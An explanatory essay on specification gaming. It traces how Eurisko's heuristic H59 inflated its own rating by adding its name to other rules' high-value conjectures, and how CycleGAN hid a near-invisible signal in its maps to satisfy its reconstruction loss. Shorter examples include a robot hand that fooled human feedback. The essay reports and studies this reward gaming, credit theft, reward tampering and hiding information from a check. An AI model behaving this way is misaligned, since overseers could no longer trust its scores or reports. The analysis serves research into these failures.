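# How Eurisko and CycleGAN gamed their own evaluation, and whether this resembles fooling a human judge

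## The two systems and what was checking them

Eurisko, an AI system from the early 1980s, and CycleGAN, one from 2017, scored well on their own internal checks without doing what those checks were meant to ensure.

Eurisko was a discovery program that Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, first conceived in 1976. It searched for new concepts and new heuristics, which are if-then rules of thumb that propose, modify or judge concepts, including other heuristics. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that one heuristic, H59, rose almost to the top of the program's usefulness scale by listing itself among the discoverers of valuable conjectures.

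CycleGAN, developed by Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues, is a system of neural networks that translates images of one kind into another and back, such as aerial photographs into street maps. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler found in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) that its maps contained a faint signal, nearly invisible to a person. The system could use that signal to rebuild the photograph, including details missing from the visible map.

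### Why a score and an outcome come apart

An evaluation mechanism scores a system's attempts, and the search or training then favours whatever improves the score. Designers need one because they cannot check every attempt themselves. Eurisko simulated battles through the night, and the CycleGAN that Chu and colleagues studied went through its training images 500 times.

Such a number measures some feature that the designer expects to accompany the outcome. If there is an easier way to produce the feature, a system can produce it without the outcome. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company DeepMind, describes a robot arm whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the block upside down, which also raises that face and is easier than lifting the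 block and placing it. To fix this, the reward must also require that the top face be above the bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. These conditions are fairly obvious once someone has seen the flipped block, but hard to think of beforehand.

The same essay traces other failures to rewards that designers give for steps toward the goal. In a boat-racing game, the goal was to finish the race quickly, but the agent also earned points for hitting green blocks on the course, so it circled and hit the same blocks over and over. Designers also make assumptions without noticing, such as that a physics simulator has no exploitable bugs. A better learning algorithm does not fix these problems, and it may even find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

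A check can also diverge from the intended behaviour by requiring something that behaviour cannot provide, as CycleGAN's did. Chu and colleagues pointed out that a single street map can correspond to a vast number of aerial photographs, differing in rooftop colour or in where the trees stand. An ordinary map therefore doesn't contain enough information to identify the photograph it came from, but the training penalised every difference between the original photograph and the rebuilt one.

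### A stored number, a loss and a person

Eurisko's evaluator was a number in the program's own memory. Each concept or heuristic had a record, which Lenat called a unit, with named fields, which he called slots. One slot, Worth, held a rating from 0 to 1000. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game that Eurisko worked on, started with a Worth of 500. Many tens of simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to make energy guns harmless. Ships that relied on them lost, and the energy gun's Worth fell to 100. Another slot, MyWorth, rated how useful the record itself had been to the program's research. It fell from 500 to 400 after attempts to draw analogies between the energy gun and other weapons led nowhere.

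In both instances, the rating changed in response to what happened in the program's experiments. But nothing guaranteed that ratings would change only for such reasons. Eurisko's heuristics ran in the same system as the ratings, and Lenat noted that the heuristics had full access to that system's code. The ratings also affected which rules ran, since Eurisko preferred rules with higher Worth, other things being equal.

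CycleGAN's evaluator was a loss, a quantity that training drives down, and other networks took part in computing it. The system has two generators, which are networks that make images. Call them F, which turns a photograph x into a map, and G, which turns a map y into a photograph. Two discriminators, networks that learn to tell real images from generated ones, push the output towards looking like a real map or a real photograph. Alongside them stands the cycle-consistency loss,

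‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

which is the penalty for any difference between an image and its reconstruction after a round trip. The formula compares the two ends of the trip. No term in it examines how the map in the middle carries the information, although Chu and colleagues explained that the hope was for the information to sit in the meaningful content of the picture. There is a second weakness. G does part of the checking, since the loss depends on what G can recover from F's map, and yet G is itself in training. It can become better at reading whatever F happens to put there. A fixed formula applied to the finished map would not have adapted in this way.

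The remaining kind of evaluator is a person who watches the result. Krakovna and colleagues cited a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues in which a simulated robot hand was learning to grasp an object from human feedback. The hand came to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. The weak point was the single viewpoint. The system could not write to this evaluator's memory, and the evaluator was not a network being trained alongside it. The robot learned from a reward model, a network trained on human judgments to predict what people will approve of, rather than from a person scoring every movement directly.

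So real systems can mix these kinds, and Eurisko did too, with Lenat as a second evaluator on top of the stored ratings. During the work on the war game, he went through the results after every twelve hours or so of machine time. He removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded "those he understood and liked". He credited the eventual tournament win about 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko. CycleGAN's loss had no human component, so whether a viewer would notice anything odd about a map had no direct effect on the score.

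Krakovna and colleagues raised another reason the evaluator's location matters. A system that acts on the world might alter the specification of its own task, a problem they called reward tampering. Every specification exists physically somewhere, as a reward function on a computer or as preferences in someone's head, though designers tend to assume that the system cannot affect it.

### How the two cases came to share a list

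Victoria Krakovna and colleagues defined specification gaming as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. Krakovna had published a catalogue of such cases in April 2018, with 30 examples, mostly from older lists, and a form for anyone to submit more. It had grown to around 60 by the time of the 2020 essay. Her criterion was that an entry should clearly be a hack, not just a poor or surprising solution.

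The two cases reached the catalogue by different routes. Johnson (1984), a journalist, described the self-crediting heuristic for a general audience in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. Stuart Armstrong copied the passage almost word for word into an online list, *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, under the label "Algorithms claiming credit in Eurisko". In *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the catalogue's spreadsheet, the Eurisko entry credits Armstrong and Catherine Olsson and lists Johnson's article as the original source. It does not cite Lenat's own paper, but the CycleGAN entry cites the research paper by Chu and colleagues directly. The CycleGAN credits also include a TechCrunch article of 31 December 2018, which suggests that the case was added to the list some months after the first release.

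A copy of a later version, *Goal Misgeneralisation*, splits each entry into the designer's intended goal and the goal expressed in the score. Four of its entries are relevant here.

| Entry | Intended goal | Goal the score expressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eurisko, authorship | Discover valuable heuristics | Raise the Worth of heuristics credited to the program |
| Eurisko, fleet | Win a war-game tournament within the spirit of the game | Win the tournament |
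| CycleGAN | Convert aerial photographs into street maps and back | Keep the recovered photograph close to the original |
| Robot hand | Grasp an object | Get good human feedback on the grasping |

Some of these one-line summaries do not match the original papers. In the earlier copy, the authorship entry describes a "game-playing agent" that "accrues points by falsely inserting its name as the author of high-value items". But Lenat reported H59 in his account of Eurisko's work on heuristics, separately from the war game. Both versions of the entry also attribute the act to the agent or algorithm as a whole, but H59 was a single rule inside Eurisko, and it inserted its own name. The difference matters because H59's rating rose while Eurisko as a whole gained nothing, and the program's records of which rules deserved to run became less accurate.

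The fleet entry is even less accurate. It concerns Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players spend a budget of a trillion credits on a fleet of warships. Eurisko designed the fleets that won the national tournaments of 1981 and 1982. Both copies of the catalogue mention a very large number of "stationary and defenseless ships", but neither fleet fits that description. Lenat described the main ship of 1981 as slow and heavily armoured, and most ships of 1982 as very fast and without armour.

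Whether the fleets belong in the catalogue depends on whose intention counts. They did exploit loopholes in the game's rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew members and put 101 aboard. The first such hit left 100, and the ship fought on as before. Lenat was content with this because he wanted to win the tournament, not to advance real naval design. The organisers were not, and they rewrote the rules. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum from the flipped Lego block to Move 37, the surprising and admired move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and that there is no objective way to tell them apart. H59 is a much clearer case than the fleets, because nobody connected with Eurisko wanted a rule that took credit for conjectures.

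The catalogue's summary of CycleGAN's behaviour is broadly right, but its statement of the intended goal is too weak. The system did convert photographs into maps and back, and both looked realistic. It was also meant to carry the information from one to the other through the visible content of the map, and it failed to do this. Chu and colleagues stated that requirement explicitly and wrote that in practice the model "learns to 'cheat'". Without the requirement, which the catalogue leaves out, the behaviour would not count as gaming.

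### In what sense the two are "non-evolutionary"

A large share of the catalogue comes from evolutionary algorithms. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each for fitness, lets the fittest reproduce with random changes, and repeats this over many generations. Seven entries in the spreadsheet are titled "Evolved creatures", among them simulated animals bred for speed that grew very tall and fell over. It is easy to see how these algorithms find loopholes, because random changes can produce a solution that exploits one and selection then keeps it.

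CycleGAN, by contrast, has a single set of networks, with no rival CycleGANs competing against it. Training adjusts the networks' weights step by step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Eurisko is harder to classify. The later copy of the catalogue labels it "Genetic algorithm", which is misleading as a description of the whole program. Eurisko kept agendas, which were ranked lists of tasks with reasons attached. It took the most promising task, gathered the relevant heuristics and ran them. When it altered a heuristic, it was generally following another heuristic, such as one for generalising any operator that had a long record of success. A standard evolutionary algorithm has no counterpart to such heuristics.

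Yet Eurisko used both mutation and selection. For the war game, it had operators that changed the number, size and weapons of the ships, and it first applied them at random. New fleets fought old ones in simulation. When a fleet won, Eurisko turned the differences between winner and loser into new design rules, which narrowed later mutations. Lenat called this a "heuristically-guided evolution process", which took 1,300 hours of computing time. Johnson wrote of "a process not unlike genetic evolution". In another project, Eurisko simulated the evolution of organisms, and Lenat found that progress was almost nil when mutation was random and quick when heuristics guided it.

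"Non-evolutionary" is therefore accurate only in the narrow sense that neither system was a standard evolutionary algorithm, which breeds a population by fitness. Eurisko still involved selection. Heuristics with a high Worth were more likely to run and to stay in the program, so a rule that raised its own rating had an advantage whether or not the rating was accurate.

### From the 1983 paper to the recovered code

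Lenat published the Eurisko paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1983, and Johnson's article followed in August 1984. CycleGAN appeared in 2017, and the paper on its hidden signal followed in December of that year. The robot-hand experiment also dates from 2017.

For four decades, outsiders had little besides these written accounts to judge what Eurisko had done. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the pseudonymous White_Flame writes that Lenat kept the source code to himself, left implementation details out of his papers, and told people who asked in recent decades that he had not kept a copy. In November 2023, White_Flame returned to a page of Lenat's doctoral thesis that gave the computer directory of AM, Eurisko's predecessor. The search that started there led to the source code of both programs in public archives. seveno4's repository, *EURISKO*, now holds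 the Eurisko code and instructions for running it in Medley Interlisp, a present-day version of the Lisp environment Lenat used.

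## What Eurisko's author and a journalist reported

Until Eurisko's source code resurfaced, outsiders knew the rule H59 only from one paragraph in Lenat's 1983 paper and the last few sentences of a 1984 article by Johnson, who had interviewed Lenat. Neither man printed the rule itself. Understanding what it did requires knowing how and why Eurisko recorded who had discovered what.

### Who made what

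A unit in Eurisko could describe almost anything, such as a weapon, a mathematical operation, a user, or even a kind of slot. Each unit was also a record in the program, so Lenat kept facts about the thing described apart from facts about the record. Slots for facts about the record had names beginning with "My". In the unit for the energy gun, the Creator slot would have held the name of the gun's inventor, while MyCreator held "DLenat", the name of the person who made the unit. He made it on 4 June 1981 by editing the unit for the nuclear missile.

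The two ratings differed in the same way. For the energy gun, Worth measured how useful the weapon was in battle, while MyWorth measured how useful the unit was to Eurisko's research: how compact it was, how little computing time it had wasted, and how many interesting analogies it had led to.

When a heuristic created a unit, Eurisko put the heuristic's name in the unit's MyCreator slot. According to Johnson, all these slots held Lenat's name when the war-game experiments began, and heuristics' names filled more and more of them as the work went on. The records used quite a bit of space, but Lenat kept them so that heuristics could look for patterns, such as those among all the units one person had entered.

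H59's rise implies that Eurisko also used records of this kind to rate heuristics. Unlike a weapon, which can be judged by whether it wins battles, a heuristic can be judged only by what it leads to, so rating one requires a record of which results it produced.

### Heuristics that edited heuristics

Every heuristic was a unit that other heuristics could change. When Lenat began trying this in 1976, the results were terrible. Each heuristic consisted of two blocks of Lisp code, an IF and a THEN, many over a page long, and small changes to so much code almost always made it useless or worse. Over six years he split the blocks among dozens of specialised slots. One slot held a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant, another held a slower test of whether it was, and another held the code for making conjectures. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits then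 often produced working heuristics.

Lenat described one such edit in detail. A heuristic called H12 had been used many times, and another heuristic was to generalise anything with a long record of success. Eurisko replaced the AND in H12's quick relevance test with OR. The new version passed that test much more often than H12 had, but it was actually relevant no more often, so Eurisko deleted it. The program then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against ever replacing AND with OR in an IF slot. Most of these rules were probably too broad, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and kept detailed records of the results. One of them and a variant of another became permanent.

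Eurisko could also replace a heuristic with a better version of it. Lenat's companion paper, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983), described a rule called R26 that used a great deal of computing time. Eurisko applied R26 to itself and got a variant that ran only when there was time to spare. The variant's Worth rose while the original's fell, and Eurisko eventually archived the original. In this case the rating worked as Lenat wanted, favoring the more useful of two competing rules.

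All of this happened in three nested loops. Eurisko selected a topic, such as games or number theory, then a task from that topic's agenda, and finally the heuristics to run. It ran a post-mortem after each step. After a task, it counted how many rules had succeeded and considered whether to put the task back on the agenda.

Lenat called the post-mortem of a single heuristic "necessarily simple". Eurisko recorded the time and space the rule had used and the units it had created. Lenat described no test of whether a result would have turned up without the heuristic that got the credit. Worth then helped decide which rules ran next, but Eurisko also favoured specific rules over general ones, fast rules over slow ones, and rules that asked the user fewer questions.

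### How H59 reached 999

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote for itself. Lenat gave no date for it. If the heuristics were numbered in the order they were created, H59 came shortly before H61, H62 and H63, which his team added by hand for the war game.

H59's Worth quickly reached 999, almost the top of the scale. The team thought the rule was an important find and examined it "quite excitedly", but at first they could not understand what was so good about it. By monitoring it carefully as it ran, they found that whenever a new conjecture appeared with a high Worth, H59 put its own name down as one of the discoverers.

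This is credit capture, in which a rule gains score because the records name it as a source of results that other rules produced. Eurisko's method for turning credits into ratings may have worked exactly as Lenat intended, but H59 corrupted the information it used. Heuristics routinely filled in slots, so H59 did not have to bypass any safeguards to do this.

Lenat did not record how a credit changed a rule's Worth, so the following arithmetic is invented, and serves only to show how such a scheme could end at 999. Suppose that every rule starts at 500 and that each credit closes a fifth of the gap between its current Worth and 1000. After n credits a rule stands at

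1000 − 500 × 0.8ⁿ.

The first credit raises the rating to 600, the second to 680 and the third to 744. If ten rules make three good conjectures each, all ten end at 744. A rule that has put its name on all 30 conjectures ends at about 999, although it discovered nothing. A rule that had made all 30 discoveries would have the same rating, so nobody could tell the two apart by their ratings.

The effect would also depend on whether the listed discoverers shared a credit. In the version above, the ten productive rules keep their full 744 and lose only their place in the ranking. If two names on a conjecture split the credit instead, so that each closes a tenth of the gap, credit capture also lowers the productive rules' scores. They end at about 636, and the rule that adds its name to every conjecture ends at about 979.

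In Lenat's description, H59 listed itself as a discoverer only of conjectures with a high Worth. This made the method effective because H59 was never credited with poor conjectures, whereas a rule that took real risks would have been.

### Why it was hard to stop

Lenat found it "particularly difficult" to prevent this kind of thing. A check could run before a name goes into the records, but it would be Lisp code in the same system as the heuristics, and the heuristics could change it.

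Eurisko did change its own code. About half of its functions had units describing them, and the program searched its code for improvements. In some places it replaced EQUAL, a Lisp test of whether two structures have the same contents, with EQ, a faster test of whether they are the same object in memory. Lenat reported occasional gains, but most of these substitutions were "downright bugs". Eurisko also discovered the category of Lisp atoms, the basic indivisible items of the language. It could then overwrite part of an atom's internal record and so damage the environment it was running in. Lenat found that hard to prevent as well.

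Lenat had hoped that Eurisko would usefully modify its own control code, but he wrote that this had always led to bugs. Eurisko therefore need not have disabled the check deliberately. If a clumsy edit happened to disable it, the ratings would then have favoured whichever rules benefited.

The team eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. This was an exception to their usual design. Lenat had argued against separating metarules (rules that operate on other rules) from ordinary ones, since any heuristic could work on any unit. The protected code differed from metarules because no heuristic could edit it.

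The protected code may have controlled write access to the credit records, or it may only have guarded a check on them. Lenat called H59 an example of a "generic type" of finessing, which suggests that his team met the problem more than once or at least expected to. However, he described no other case and did not report whether any later rule got around the repair.

### Johnson's version

Johnson introduced the episode as one of the program's bugs, after mentioning "mutant" heuristics that did little except trigger themselves in an endless loop. The rule he described has no number and works somewhat differently.

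| | 1983 paper | 1984 article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the rule acted | When a new conjecture appeared with high Worth | After searching the pool of new concepts |
| What it signed | Conjectures | The concepts with the highest Worth |
| Where its name went | Among the discoverers | Into the My Creator slots |
| Its own Worth | Quickly reached 999 | Kept rising |
| Other uses of the rule | Not mentioned | None |
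| Repair | Protected code | Not mentioned |

Some of these differences may just be a journalist's simplification, since a conjecture could be considered a kind of concept. The difference in timing is more substantial. One rule adds its name to each conjecture as it is discovered, while Johnson's adds its name to concepts already discovered. That is possible only if credit can be changed afterwards, and it means the rule could be credited with concepts older than itself.

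In Lenat's printed EnergyGun unit, lists are in parentheses, but the MyCreator slot holds a bare name. If that slot had room for only one name, a rule that inserted its own would have erased the true creator's. Lenat's phrase "one of the discoverers" implies that H59 added its name without removing the others. Conjectures may have had a separate slot for discoverers, but Lenat did not describe one.

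Johnson interviewed Lenat and quoted his paper, so his version either paraphrases the paper or repeats what Lenat told him, and it does not independently confirm Lenat's account. Neither man identified the run in which the rule appeared, the subject Eurisko was working on, or the conjectures the rule put its name on. Neither explained how a credit affected Worth. Johnson added the often-repeated description that the heuristic "had learned how to cheat".

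In a later summary, Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg write that H59 put its name on other useful heuristics, and that this would cause Eurisko to use H59 more often. Neither Lenat nor Johnson reported that effect. It is a reasonable inference, since Eurisko preferred rules with higher Worth, but it did so only when other considerations were equal, and no one published a count of how often H59 ran.

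### The rule against machine-made rules

Right after discussing H59, Lenat described a bug he considered even stranger. During what he called a "daring but ill-advised experiment" by Eurisko, a heuristic arose that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. Eurisko happened to choose this heuristic, which was itself machine-made, as one of the first to eliminate, and that ended the problem.

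Forsyth retold the story a year later in *The Expert Systems Phenomenon* (1984), with changes. In his version, Eurisko had noticed that human rules tended to be better than its own, a motive Lenat did not mention. Forsyth also presented the rule as an IF-THEN statement and changed "one of the first" to the very first. Because the story has a single source, these changes are a good reason to go back to Lenat's wording for H59 too.

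This second bug showed that a single bad rule could have removed everything Eurisko had learned about how to make discoveries. Lenat credited luck with preventing that loss. The bug was not a case of gaming the evaluation, because it didn't benefit the rule.

### What the war-game fleets exploited

The fleets that won the Traveller tournaments also depended on loopholes, but in a game that other people had written and refereed. Lenat's team typed in 146 units to describe the game, covering weapons, kinds of damage and the activity of playing a game, and gave Eurisko a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had calculated that roughly this kind of fleet was optimal, and most entrants in 1981 brought something similar.

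Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, 75 of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missile weapons. According to Lenat, in a typical tournament battle Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost about 5. After the second exchange, Eurisko had 70 ships left and the enemy had 11. After two more, Eurisko had 46 and the enemy had 1. Johnson reported that about 10,000 simulated battles went into this design.

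The stranger ships came from accidents in those simulations. In one battle a small lifeboat was the only survivor on its side, and round after round nothing could hit it. Eurisko made a rule of including such a ship, and then designed another type to destroy any that an opponent brought. In the 1981 final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if the battle went badly he could leave only the unhittable ship at the front, withdraw and repair the others, and start again, as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

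The organisers banned repairs and made other rule changes for 1982, and Eurisko found new loopholes. Lenat mentioned a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

A fleet design had to win battles to score well. Eurisko's simulator ran inside the same system as its heuristics, so a fleet might have won there by exploiting an error in the simulator, but it would then have failed against human opponents at the tournament. A heuristic that only put its own name on other heuristics' design rules would not have helped a fleet win. H59 had no such outside test, and its high rating was found not to reflect a useful rule only because people were watching the program.

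Other people also wrote about the tournaments, which allows a check on Lenat's account. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft of rule changes dated 4 February 1982, survives among Lenat's files at Stanford. Housman, who ran some of the tournament play, wrote that the past year's winners had been "Rocks" armed with missiles. He objected to ships that were impossible to hit, unrealistically fast repairs, and single batteries of weapons that designers bought only to absorb damage. Lenat described all of these features in his own fleet.

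But Housman wrote about designers and tournaments in the plural and did not mention a computer, so other players may have known some of the loopholes. Lenat also acknowledged that a similar, less extreme fleet had come second in 1981. This makes it less likely that Eurisko alone discovered these tricks, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether they worked.

In *HG Starships*, a 1995 discussion on a players' mailing list, Munn, Clark and colleagues reported that the game's own journal had printed Lenat's winning fleet, again with no mention of a computer. One of them posted a list of 96 ships, with 75 in the main class and an agility rating of 2 for that class. These figures match Lenat's paper. A smaller detail differs, since the list has seven of the small, fast ships that players take to be the lifeboat design, each with a battery of weapons, while Lenat wrote of one ship that was "purely defensive".

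The 1982 fleet is much harder to check. In *CT Only*, a thread on a players' forum, Pete asked for its composition and got no answer. Another player objected that the published rules contain nothing about a fleet scuttling its own ships. Housman's draft, though, proposed letting players abandon damaged ships, which would then no longer count. That rule would have allowed something close to what Lenat described, but it is unclear whether the organisers adopted it.

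### Lenat as judge and witness

Lenat also influenced the ratings by deleting some heuristics and rewarding others in his regular reviews of the results. A heuristic's high Worth could thus reflect its results, the credits on record or Lenat's approval, and he did not separate these for any heuristic.

These reviews affected what counted as a discovery. According to Lenat, Eurisko found, more or less by accident, fighters that could carry themselves into battle without a carrier ship, and did not properly appreciate the idea. He presented this design as one application of R7, a heuristic for making two separate things coincide, and the use of warships as fuel tenders as another. But he wrote that R7 "caused us to consider" the tenders, which leaves open whether the program or the people had that idea. In mathematics, Lenat reported, Eurisko examined another thousand concepts in about 500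 hours and rated 200 of them interesting, and people who later inspected those 200 agreed. Determining how much Eurisko did without help would require the logs of its 1981 runs.

Human judges also discovered H59. The team rewarded rules they understood, and they did not understand this one, but it was its high rating that led them to look. In the invented example, a rule that put its name on only three of the 30 conjectures would be rated 744, the same as every productive rule, so nobody would have a reason to inspect its unit.

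Lenat's word is thus the only direct evidence for H59. His account of the 1981 tournament can be checked against other documents, and he was right about the size of the fleet, its main ship and the loopholes it used, but less exact about the specialty ships. This is good reason to accept that a rule did collect credit for other rules' conjectures, and that his team had trouble preventing it. That the story reports a fault in his own program also makes it more credible, though he had some reason to tell it well because the fault is entertaining and makes the program look clever.

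His testimony is much weaker on anything that needs a measurement. "Quickly" could mean an hour or a week, and 999 is a single reading with no record of earlier values. He also edited the heuristics by hand every morning, so he would have trouble saying from memory which of them arose without his help.

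## What the recovered Eurisko code and run logs show

Eurisko's source code and some of its run logs have been public since late 2023. In logs from March 1981, rules wrote their own names into the credit records, and random edits sometimes changed which rule a record named. H59 does not appear in these logs, which probably predate it.

### How the files became readable

Lenat died in August 2023, according to a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. His Stanford files were in SAILDART, a public archive of old Stanford computer files that Bruce Baumgart created and hosts. The files were password-protected until Lenat's death, and White_Flame says this is why earlier searches never found them. "AM" is also useless as a search term, so White_Flame searched for the filenames that Lenat's thesis listed for anyone who wanted to steal the program. Besides AM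 and Eurisko, Lenat's directories held material on Traveller.

It was not obvious which files made up Eurisko, though White_Flame thought the program might be complete. The user seveno4 then got it running "with almost no changes" in Medley, the final release of Interlisp. *The Medley Interlisp Project* (Young, Masinter and colleagues, 2025) describes the effort to make Medley usable on modern computers. The Interlisp project's page *What people are saying* mentions a video of someone called Eugene demonstrating Eurisko in Medley.

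The main file in seveno4's repository of Lenat's program is called EUR, and Lenat loaded a file of that name during a run on 20 March 1981. Neither White_Flame's account nor the repository's instructions date the surviving copy. Lenat was adding rules almost weekly, so which rules the copy contains depends on when it was saved. His later work on the program at Xerox is probably lost, because he kept it in a saved image of his computer's entire memory.

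### How the records named a rule

The earliest of three logs from that month begins at 1:28 a.m. on 20 March. Lenat (1981) had Eurisko gather examples of number concepts and then turn to its own heuristics. Each task on the agenda was a short record. One had a priority of 825, the unit PerfSquare (perfect squares), the slot Examples, a reason for looking for examples, and the tag "CreditTo H7", which identified the rule that had proposed the task.

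A tag could hold several names. When H1 proposed making specialised versions of a rule, H5 chose which slots to change and put its own name in front of H1's, so the new tasks carried the tag "CreditTo H5 H1". Both rules contain a line of code that writes the rule's own name into the tag, so adding a name to a credit record was behaviour Lenat had designed. H59 differed because it added its name to the credit records of results that other rules had produced.

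Finished units had a separate slot called Creditors. Lenat stopped the run of 20 March to look at one of the rules that used it, H2, which he summarised as "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage". After a task that created new units, H2 collected the names of their creditors. It picked out any creditor with a certain number of recorded applications if none of the results had an application of its own. If such a creditor's Worth was 175 or less, H2 ran a set of "hindsight" rules on it and then deleted it.

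H2's code treats Creditors as a list of names, which fits Lenat's account of H59 better than a single-name slot would. Being on the list could hurt a rule as well as help it, but one productive result was enough to exempt the rule from H2. If H59's borrowed credits counted as its own results, H2 would not have acted against it.

### Copies that credited other rules

H1 was a rule for creating specialised versions of any operation that was only occasionally useful. H1 was itself only occasionally useful, so Eurisko applied H1 to H1. In the first 217 tasks of the run, Eurisko made 42 copies of H1, each with a random edit to one slot.

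| What the edit changed | Copies |
| --- | --- |
| Wording of the rule's description or of its printed messages | 15 |
| The copy's own Worth | 7 |
| The rule's category, or its list of specialised versions | 7 |
| Conditions for running | 5 |
| Code that writes and rates a conjecture | 5 |
| Code that adds a task to the agenda, including the credit line | 3 |

Most copies credited themselves correctly. H1-5, for example, put "H1-5" on the tasks it proposed, so Eurisko must have replaced the parent's name with the copy's when it duplicated the code. But it evidently did not do this in the slot it had just edited, because in all three copies with an edited agenda slot, the credit line has some other rule's name.

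One of these errors left H1's name in the credit line of its copy H1-2, which affected credit later in the same run. When Eurisko returned to H1 at Task 137, H1 and its first five copies each proposed specialising H1 again, and Eurisko put H1-2's proposal on the agenda with credit to H1. In the tasks that followed, Eurisko made ten new rules under H1's name, six of which came from H1-2's proposal. H1 was therefore credited with another rule's work about three months before the war-game tournament, although no rule had done anything to cause this.

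The copy H1-11 went further astray. Its credit line reads

`(LIST (QUOTE CreditTo) (QUOTE H1-2))`

This makes a two-item list from the label CreditTo and the name H1-2. (QUOTE tells Lisp to use a word itself, not its value.) Any task that H1-11 proposed would have earned credit for H1-2, which was neither H1-11 nor its parent. A random edit had a similar effect when Eurisko generalised H5, in the log of 29 March (Lenat, 1981). The new version, H5-2, would have added its sibling H5-1 to the credit list.

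In these accidents, rules gave away credit for their own proposals. To take credit as H59 did, a rule had to wait for a new conjecture, check that its Worth was high, and write a name into its record. In March, rules could already do each of these things. H2 ran after tasks and looked up the creditors of new units, while H1 tested whether results had a high Worth and filled in the slots of new conjectures.

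But the abilities were spread over different rules. The usual edit changed a single slot, either replacing one name or number with another or deleting some words. One such edit could easily misdirect a credit, but turning H1 into H59 would have taken several, or a more powerful way of combining rules.

### Edits that changed the ratings

Random edits also reached the code that rated conjectures. Suppose that rule R makes a conjecture about an operation f, and that p is the share of f's results with a high Worth. H1's code sets the conjecture's rating to

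Worth = ½ [N + ½ (Worth of R + Worth of f)],

where N measures how close p is to one tenth. A quarter of the rating therefore comes from the Worth of the rule that made the conjecture. If R's Worth went from 700 to 999, its next conjecture would be rated about 75 points higher, with no change in the evidence. If good conjectures in turn raised the Worth of their discoverers, as the story of H59 implies, then an inflated rating would have helped to sustain itself.

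On 20 March, one edit replaced R's name in this calculation, so the copy H1-3 used H1-2's Worth to rate its own conjectures. The other two logs show the same error. A copy of H1 used H1-2's Worth in the 24 March run (Lenat, 1981), and another used H1-1's on 29 March. These swaps made little difference at the time because copies began with nearly the same Worth as their parent. Another edit could have done more damage. Eurisko had accidentally made a duplicate of the Worth slot, Worth-2, and the copy H1-12 would have stored its conjectures' ratings there instead of in the real slot.

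A rule's rating could also change without any credits, because it was stored in a slot, Worth, that Eurisko could edit like any other. The edits to Worth on 20 March all lowered it, since Eurisko specialised a number by choosing a smaller one. One copy, H1-10, went from 707 to 127. Eurisko made H1-10 in Task 151 but did not look for applications of it until Task 223. It made H1-11 in Task 153 with its rating intact, and looked for applications of it in the next task.

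When Eurisko generalised a number, it made the number larger. On 29 March, it generalised H19, a rule that deletes new units if they duplicate old ones, and produced a copy with a Worth of 814 instead of 150. Another rule, H4, proposed tasks about new rules, and the priority of each task was the average of the new rule's Worth and H4's Worth of 702. The edit therefore raised the priority of the copy's next task from 426 to 758.

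That is a more direct way to a high score than H59's, but it failed almost at once. Eurisko reported that the copy seemed "indistinguishable from pre-existing units" and had to be destroyed. The check compared the slots that define what a unit is, and Worth was not among them, so a copy that differed only in Worth looked like a duplicate. A rule that did something new would have passed even with an inflated rating. The check was also new, since copies that differed from H1 only in Worth had survived on 20 March.

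### Looking for H59

The numbered heuristics went up to H12 on 20 March, H15 on 24 March and H19 on 29 March. If Lenat numbered them in order, H59 would date from the following months, when his team was preparing for the war game.

Lenat described H59 as one of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, but its name does not fit the pattern in the logs. Eurisko named a new version of a rule after its parent, as with H1-11 and H5-2, while H59 has a plain number, like the rules Lenat wrote himself. By the end of March the program had already written dozens of heuristics. Lenat may have renamed machine-made rules that looked worth keeping and meant that H59 was among the first of those. He may also have changed the naming scheme, or Eurisko may have built H59 by some method other than copying and editing.

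The code that turned credit into Worth is also missing from the logs, although ratings changed during a run. H1's Worth was 705 at Task 143, 707 at Task 151 and 713 at Task 200. These changes do not fit the simplest explanation, that H1 earned a fixed number of points for each new unit made under its name. H1 gained two points while two such units were made, then six points while five were made, and then none while two more were made. Something else affected the rating, and it may have been unrelated to credit.

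Lenat may have made the larger changes in Worth by hand. H5 had a Worth of 709 in the middle of the run on 24 March but only 151 on 29 March, a much larger drop than the small steps within a run. By 29 March, more selective versions called H5Criterial and H5Good were choosing which slots to change, so he may have demoted the old rule.

Neither White_Flame nor seveno4 mentions finding H59 or the missing code in the source file. Even a copy of Eurisko from the right month might lack H59, since Lenat could have deleted the rule once he understood it. Running the program again would not show whether the original run produced H59, because Eurisko chose many of its edits at random and a new run would take a different course. But many runs could show how often Eurisko creates rules that divert credit, and whether those rules' ratings then rise.

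For now, the logs make Lenat's story plausible but don't confirm it. They show that rules wrote their own names into credit records, that random edits could change those names, and that ratings affected what Eurisko did next. But they contain no rule that put its own name on other rules' conjectures, and no rule with a rating near 999.

### How much the programs did unaided

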